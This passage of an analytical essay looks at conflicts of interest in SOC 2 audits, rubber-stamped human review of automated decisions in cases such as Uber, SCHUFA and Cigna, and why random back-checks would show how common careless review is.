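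*SOC engagements*, in the Journal of Accountancy, warns that an auditor's independence is at risk if one vendor supplies many of its clients, sets its deadlines or sells the audit and the software as a package for a fixed fee. According to Deepdelver, Delve first quoted $15,000 for SOC 2 and eventually settled for $6,000, with a second certification and a penetration test included. The Gujarat experiment addressed a similar conflict by paying auditors from a central fund. The AICPA's guidance leaves it to each auditor to spot the threat and, if necessary, turn down the work.

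The AICPA also proposed new SOC 2 criteria in late October 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), who works for a compliance vendor, reports that they would add resilience testing, data disposal and more attention to AI risk, and would apply to engagements beginning on or after 31 December 2027. Better criteria would help honest auditors ask better questions, but would make little difference when someone had filled in the report's answers beforehand.

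### How the cases came to light

Anyone with a browser could test the Honda, Todd Snyder and accessiBe products. In the Uber, SCHUFA, Cigna and Delve disputes, most of what went wrong happened inside a company, and exposing it took unusual persistence or luck. A union backed the Uber drivers. OQ pursued SCHUFA, a credit agency, to the EU's highest court. The Cigna figures came from internal records, and the Delve reports came from a badly protected spreadsheet.

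Cases that surface this way show that a signed review can be empty, and the two European rulings show that judges can refuse to accept one. But these cases don't show how many companies have the same problem. Four companies might become known for rubber-stamping their AI's decisions whether 30 in 1,000 were doing it or 600. Careful reviewers rarely make the news or end up in court, which makes ordinary practice look worse than it is. But bad practice also stays hidden, because most people affected by a careless review never challenge it, as Cigna's estimate of a 5% appeal rate suggests.

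The Gujarat researchers avoided both problems because their random back-checks included plants that nobody had accused of anything. A financial regulator could similarly pick 50 banks at random, take 100 refusals from each and have someone decide them again from the full file.
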